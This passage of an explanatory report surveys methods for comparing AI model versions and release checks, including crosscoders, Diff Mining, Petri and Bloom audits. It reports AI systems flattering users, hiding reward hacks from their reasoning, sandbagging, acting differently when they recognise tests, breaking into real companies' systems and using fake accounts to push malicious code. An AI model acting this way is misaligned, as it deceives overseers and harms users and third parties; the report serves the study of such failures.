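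The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. The researchers apply it to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, as that model reads each request together with an answer. For every feature, they count how many answers from each of the two models being compared activate it. They keep the features whose counts differ most, and a language model turns these into hypotheses in plain English.

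A judge model then checks each hypothesis on 500 new requests, without knowing which model is supposed to show the behaviour. Kempf and colleagues scored the results on three criteria. The first is generalisation, or whether a hypothesis holds on new requests. They split it into frequency, the share of requests on which the behaviour appears, and accuracy, the share of those on which the predicted model shows it more. A score based on earlier work merges the two into

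frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A difference that appears on 10% of requests and always points to the right model scores 0.1 on that measure, and so does one that appears on every request but points to the right model only 55% of the time. Reporting frequency and accuracy separately keeps developers from mistaking a rare but reliable difference for an unreliable one.

The other criteria are interestingness, which is how much a confirmed difference would matter to a researcher or developer, and abstraction, which ranges from single tokens to whole ways of responding. Three language models rated both from 1 to 5.

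The researchers tested three pairs of models. They compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and Gemma 2 9B with a copy fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman. They also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. The table gives some of the hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical or dangerous advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
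| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Original Gemma gives more structured explanations | Autoencoder | 97.9% | 86.8% |
| Stable Gemini prefers continuous prose | Language model | 84.6% | 15.6% |
| Preview Gemini uses more table symbols | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |

The language-model and autoencoder methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3, against 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder method. For example, the language model identified a preference for tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. A developer can therefore get useful results without an autoencoder.

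Both methods were less reliable on the two Gemini versions, the only pair of real releases. The language model averaged 63% accuracy on that pair and the autoencoder 72%, compared with over 87% on the fine-tuned pairs. Many of the Gemini differences concerned formatting, though a count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Neither method found the assumption planted in Gemma that the user is a woman. The fine-tuned model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 requests gave it much chance to appear. Kempf and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of those requests from both versions of the model. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions.

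Diversity collapse is also hard to see when developers sample only one answer per request. In a side experiment, the researchers found points in a reply where the two Gemini versions disagreed most about the next token, and sampled 20 continuations from each version. On a request about a faulty computer mouse, the stable version wrote nearly the same heading 18 times out of 20, while the preview's headings varied. Most of the differences found this way were in formatting, but repeated sampling did make the sameness visible.

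### Letting an agent choose the prompts

If ordinary requests don't reveal a difference between two models, a language model can write prompts that might. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that questions both models for up to ten rounds, using the answers to decide what to ask next. The agent is instructed to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair of models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting findings.

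Some of these findings were losses that nobody had told the agent to look for. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about men and women with varied names. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a crisis helpline when it refused a violent request, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the request mentioned self-harm. The researchers call the older habit "over-triggering", so its loss may be an improvement.

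The agent missed the planted assumption in Gemma too, but it found a side effect that matters more. In conversations about safety, the original Gemma said that it was an AI and stated its limits, for instance that it couldn't give medical advice. The fine-tuned version offered support without these disclosures. Training meant to teach an assumption about gender had apparently also removed a useful behaviour.

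These findings come from spot checks rather than measured rates, but the controls are encouraging. The agent seldom reported a difference between two identical models. When the researchers gave one model a hidden rule, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words, the agent often identified the behaviour but was worse at working out what triggered it. When the changes were subtle, such as answers about 10% longer, it also did better than an agent that could question only the altered model.

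### Features learned from both models

Answers reveal a behaviour only if a model happens to show it. Crosscoders compare internal activity instead, by learning one set of features for two models together. Researchers feed the same text to both models and record the activity in a middle layer. The crosscoder converts the two recordings into a single list of feature strengths, keeps the strongest, and tries to rebuild each model's activity from them. Each feature has a separate vector for each model, and training adjusts these vectors to make the rebuilt activity more accurate. If a feature's vectors have lengths a in model A and b in model B, the ratio

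R = a / (a + b)

is near 1 for a feature that only A uses, near 0 for one that only B uses, and near 0.5 for a shared one.

Training favours features the two models share, because one list has to serve both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved part of the list for features unique to each model. In a simulation where they knew the true differences, this recovered more of them but usually produced more false ones too.

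They then compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found an unexpected feature that controlled copyright refusals. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Reversing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the protected text instead of reciting it.

Most of the features that seemed to belong to one model didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs. In a comparison of Llama with Qwen, a feature for praising the United States as exceptional appeared in two of three runs. In preliminary tests, the method worked poorly for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison developers most often need. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts crosscoders to that case. Fine-tuning can also cause false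 alarms, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), because it can rotate the direction that represents a feature. A feature that seems to be missing may then only look different.

The ratio R treats both models alike, so it can also identify features that only the old model uses, and each of these is a possible loss. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses crosscoders to look for side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning, and its results suggest that training gradually suppressed or removed some of the original model's features. But a model can lose a behaviour and keep the feature behind it. Luo and colleagues' grammar model stopped using the deleted rules long before its representation of them decayed. A crosscoder trained between those two points could have classed the rules as shared by both models.

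Anthropic has applied diffing to its own models. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that they had tracked features through the training of sleeper agents, models that misbehave when their input contains a trigger, and isolated features linked to the planted misbehaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic later used diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how awareness of being tested emerged during training.

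### Tokens that training made more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for traces of training in text that may have nothing to do with it. For every token in the vocabulary, they compute

Δ = logit in the new model − logit in the old model

at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, they note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The tokens that appear most often in these lists serve as a fingerprint of the training.

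One test model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average, which makes the token about 19 times as likely relative to one whose logit didn't change. Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the one in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which uses the average difference in internal activity. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as baking text. It also found "cats" and "kitten" in a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone.

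A harder case was a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, then trained again to hide them. The fingerprint contained tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For instance, "chocolate" matched a claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The choice of text mattered, since tokens for a claim about colour words in Spanish appeared with multilingual text.

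So the method may have missed up to two-thirds of the claims, and the tokens it finds only show an auditor where to look. The token "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, doesn't show what the model believes about Kotlin code. When the researchers simply averaged the changes in logits, they got noisy results or none. The method also works only if the two models divide text into the same tokens. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the leading tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Doubts in a model's reasoning don't always reach its answers, as with s1.1, so a developer who read these tokens as a gain in hedging could be wrong.

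Diff Mining keeps only the tokens whose logits rose, so it isn't set up to find losses. Swapping the two models would list the tokens whose logits fell, but that list would probably be harder to read, because SFT concentrates gains on the tokens in the training data and spreads losses over all the others. In the simplest case, one step raises the logit of the training example's next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the example's next token has a probability of 90% and a word that opens a warning has 2%, the rise is proportional to 0.10 and the fall in the warning word's logit is proportional to 0.02.

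### Automated audits

Developers also use agents to examine one model at a time. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, gives an auditor model a scenario to act out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 scenarios, each run with two auditors and scored by three judges, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since replaced, did best overall, and Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. Many models recognise that they are in a test and may behave better as a result. More realistic scenarios led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested.

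Nearly all of Petri's scores measure harmful or unwanted traits, such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Only one, labelled "admirable", measures something good. If a new model stopped volunteering warnings, its scores for deception and misuse could stay the same.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures a single behaviour chosen by the researcher. A language model reads a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios and acts them out, and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues tested the tool on ten models given odd instructions, such as to promote themselves. It distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The tenth model promoted itself just as much without them. On 40 conversations, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

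Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering behaviours and Bloom for measuring them, and Anthropic has since integrated the two. Bloom could measure wanted behaviours as easily as harmful ones. But by default, its agent keeps going until the behaviour appears or the turns run out, so a new model that warns only after repeated prompting could score as well as an old one that warned immediately. Using Bloom's option for fixed, single-message tests would avoid this.

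### Why a loss is harder to notice than a gain

Most of these methods have been shown to work on behaviours that someone added, such as harmful financial advice, false beliefs or replies in French. Such tests may be too easy, even for judging how well the methods find added behaviours. Minder and colleagues found that training on a narrow topic leaves strong traces in a model's activity, and that these traces weaken when the training data is more mixed.

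A language model that compares an old answer with a new one can report losses as easily as gains, such as a warning that appears only in the old answer. The hypotheses that the original Gemma gave more structured explanations and that the stable Gemini wrote more continuous prose each describe something the other version did less.

The difficulty is choosing prompts that reveal the loss. Comparing the old and new models shows a difference only on prompts where at least one of them shows the behaviour. A developer looking for an added behaviour can write prompts based on what went into the new model's training, but a lost behaviour could be anything the old model ever did. A lost minority behaviour is also harder to find because it was rare from the start, whereas training tends to make an added behaviour common. An audit of the new model alone can't discover that a behaviour is missing unless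 the auditor already expects to see it.

In the earlier example of warnings that halved in frequency, only the old model gave a warning in 15 of 1,000 pairs of answers, and only the new model did in five. If the language model detected all 20 differences, 75% would point to the old model. That exceeds Kempf and colleagues' 65% cutoff, so the method could suggest this loss. But it could not confirm the loss, because the 500 new requests would yield only about ten more differences, and a split of at least 8 to 2 in the expected direction occurs by chance more than 5% of the time.

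Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise that tested whether auditors could find reduced abilities in five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. An accidental loss would involve no deception, but it could affect a behaviour that no benchmark covers.

### Starting from the old model's unusual answers

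Developers could start by looking for things the old model rarely does, which doesn't require guessing what training might have removed. This is a proposal rather than an established method. The developers would collect perhaps 20 of the old model's answers to each of 5,000 real requests. A language model would pick out answers that do something most other answers to the same request don't, such as questioning a figure. It would also look for behaviour that is rare across all the answers, because the first comparison would miss a warning that most answers to a request include, even if only one request in a thousand calls for it. People would then group the unusual answers and discard the groups that are merely errors.

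For each remaining answer y to a prompt x, the developer would compute

D = log p_old(y | x) − log p_new(y | x),

which is large if the new model has become much less likely to write that answer. Averaged over all the old model's answers, D is the forward KL divergence, which is positive whenever the two models differ. A group would therefore be suspicious only if its average D were well above that of ordinary answers of similar length. Plyusov and colleagues made a similar measurement when they tracked the probabilities of rare correct solutions in mathematics. In ordinary prose, D also rises if the new model says the same thing in different words. The developer would still have to write new prompts that call for the suspect behaviour and compare both versions on them.

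A technique from Goodfire, an interpretability company, could make rare answers easier to collect. To expose behaviours that training added, Goodfire samples text from the exaggerated logits

after + α × (after − before),

where α is positive. Reversing the roles would exaggerate what training removed:

before + α × (before − after).

If a reply contains a warning only when it starts with a particular token, and training cut that token's probability from 2% to 1%, setting α to 5 would raise the probability to about 41%. A handful of samples would then show the warning. Kocher and colleagues caution that a large α can make the text incoherent.

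### Removing a behaviour on purpose

A fair test of all these methods would be to remove a known rare behaviour and measure how often each method detects the loss. This is also a proposal, though it extends Rath's approach of altering recorded answers to see which bias scores would change.

Developers don't need to retrain a model to test methods that use only its answers. Google DeepMind planted some of its subtle changes by having a model rewrite its own answers with as few other edits as possible. A developer could use the same technique to delete warnings from half or all of the answers that contain them. The altered answers would differ from the originals mainly in one known way, and by a known amount.

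Testing crosscoders and Diff Mining requires a real change in the weights. The developer could fine-tune two copies of the old model on its own answers, leaving every answer that contains a warning out of one copy's data. The developer would then need to count the warnings in that copy's answers to confirm that it had lost the habit. Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than with the original, would keep the general side effects of fine-tuning, such as Gemma's shorter answers, from being mistaken for the planted loss.

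Every method would get the same number of prompts and no hint about what was missing. Testing 100 different behaviours at a given starting rate would give the measured detection rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Running each method on two copies trained on the same complete data would show how often it raises a false alarm.

Swapping the old and new models in the comparison would turn every planted loss into a planted gain of the same size. If a method detected the gains more often than the losses, the method itself would be biased, as Diff Mining probably is. If it detected both equally rarely, the developer would need more or better prompts.

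## What have developers' own release checks caught and missed?

No one has yet tested release checks on behaviours removed on purpose, so the best evidence of how the checks perform comes from developers' accounts of changes in their own models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the most detailed, describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. It was also less ready to disagree with them than the previous version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

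### An update that agreed too readily

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one included fresher data, better use of what the model remembers about a user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

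The formula for the optimum of reward training shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a candid reply earns 0.03 more reward than a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts that lead by 0.02. With β = 0.01 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal model is candid 95% of the time before the changes, 73% after either one and 27% after both.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release:

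| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o and its researchers were studying related traits. Nobody had asked the hands-on testers to look for it either, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, mainly because of the user trial, and later called that the wrong decision.

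The user trial was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just begun to reward the model for earning good ratings, so it should have done well in the trial. The testers' unease turned out to be the better signal, but one success doesn't show how far to trust such impressions. To judge that, we would need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

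OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. In its first explanation, which Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and said it would block launches over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It accepts that its tests will still miss subtle changes that only show up in real use. Users noticed the change in GPT-4o because it affected so many conversations. Two days of user feedback would be unlikely to reveal a smaller change, such as a new version volunteering warnings on 1% of prompts instead of 2%.

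### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's example concerns how candid a model is in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to find out what the model is doing, including whether it is reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader by a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

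*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have suggested that the penalty was working. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Google could see this because it checked the solutions as well as the reasoning. Any test of candour likewise has to count the occasions that call for an admission as well as the admissions.

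Google also ran a comparable control in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. Google gives the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

### What system cards compare

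Developers publish a system card or similar safety report with most major models, and many of these reports compare the new model with earlier ones. Some comparisons show that the new model is worse in some respect, such as Claude Opus 4.8's weaker resistance to prompt injection. Google acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is markedly harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

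The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has numbers for a change of this kind. Anthropic's published constitution for its models asks them to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. To see whether they do, Anthropic examines transcripts of automated audits. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this recognition was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results:

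| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic caught this change before anyone outside could have, because measuring it requires access to the model's internal states. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition altered the model's behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test and one that adds a remark about the test could both score 6, though only the first makes the model look safer than it is. The figures show that Mythos 5.2 became less consistent by this measure, but not which of its other test results to distrust.

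### Outside reviewers and old versions

In 2023, outsiders who suspected that a model had changed could test it only through the developer's service. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the test counted as a failure even if the code was correct. They added that every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the default answer had changed, but neither version could tell whether a number was prime.

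Some outside reviewers now see more than a model's answers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Material missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. That review used only the report. In the same month, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, without a veto over what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

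Preparing material for outsiders can also expose gaps in a developer's own search. A misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet during security tests, and some of them broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Because Anthropic had kept the records, it could then scan about 481 million transcripts, and it found no other incidents as serious.

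A developer who thinks of a new test can run it on an old model only if the weights still exist. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Cheng gives an example of what a late test can reveal: Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

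A fair comparison needs the old prompts and settings as well as the old weights, because the weights alone won't reproduce what users saw. OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o, for example, changed the system prompt and left the weights unchanged. A developer's promise to keep old weights also doesn't give outsiders the right to run them, so they still depend on the developer to grant access or run the test itself.

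### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found this increasingly doubtful. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI summarises the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技.

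Let a be the share of test prompts on which recognition changes what the model does, t the rate of some behaviour on those prompts, and u its rate in ordinary use. The tester then measures

a × t + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose an old version of a model gives warnings on 2% of all prompts. A new version still does so on 2% of the prompts it recognises as tests, but on only 1% of other prompts, so users lose half the warnings. If the new version recognises 43% of test prompts as tests, the tester measures a warning rate of 1.43% and needs about 8,100 prompts per version to detect the change, compared with 2,300 if it recognised none. If it recognises 96%, the measured rate is 1.96% and the tester needs about 1.9 million prompts per version.

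The second case is probably too pessimistic. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then carry on as usual, so 96% is an upper limit on *a* for that test. The system card's 43% is closer to what *a* represents, but it comes from audits, which probably look more like tests than a question about a household budget does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

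A model's recognition that it is being tested can also exaggerate the difference between two versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line |
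|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version cheated less both with and without the line, but the gap was 23 percentage points without it and 46 with it. Across peralice's whole benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. Peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, so the benchmark may show an improvement that users won't see. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

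Evaluators can agree on a test's results but disagree about what they mean, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

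Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test won't settle such disputes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored, and AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve far harder problems than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. A new version's reasoning may therefore show less suspicion than an old one's even if it recognises just as many tests. Developers could instead use peralice's method and run both versions with and without a line announcing the test. If the difference between the versions changes, recognition is affecting the comparison, but an unchanged difference doesn't rule this out, because both models may have identified the test without being told.
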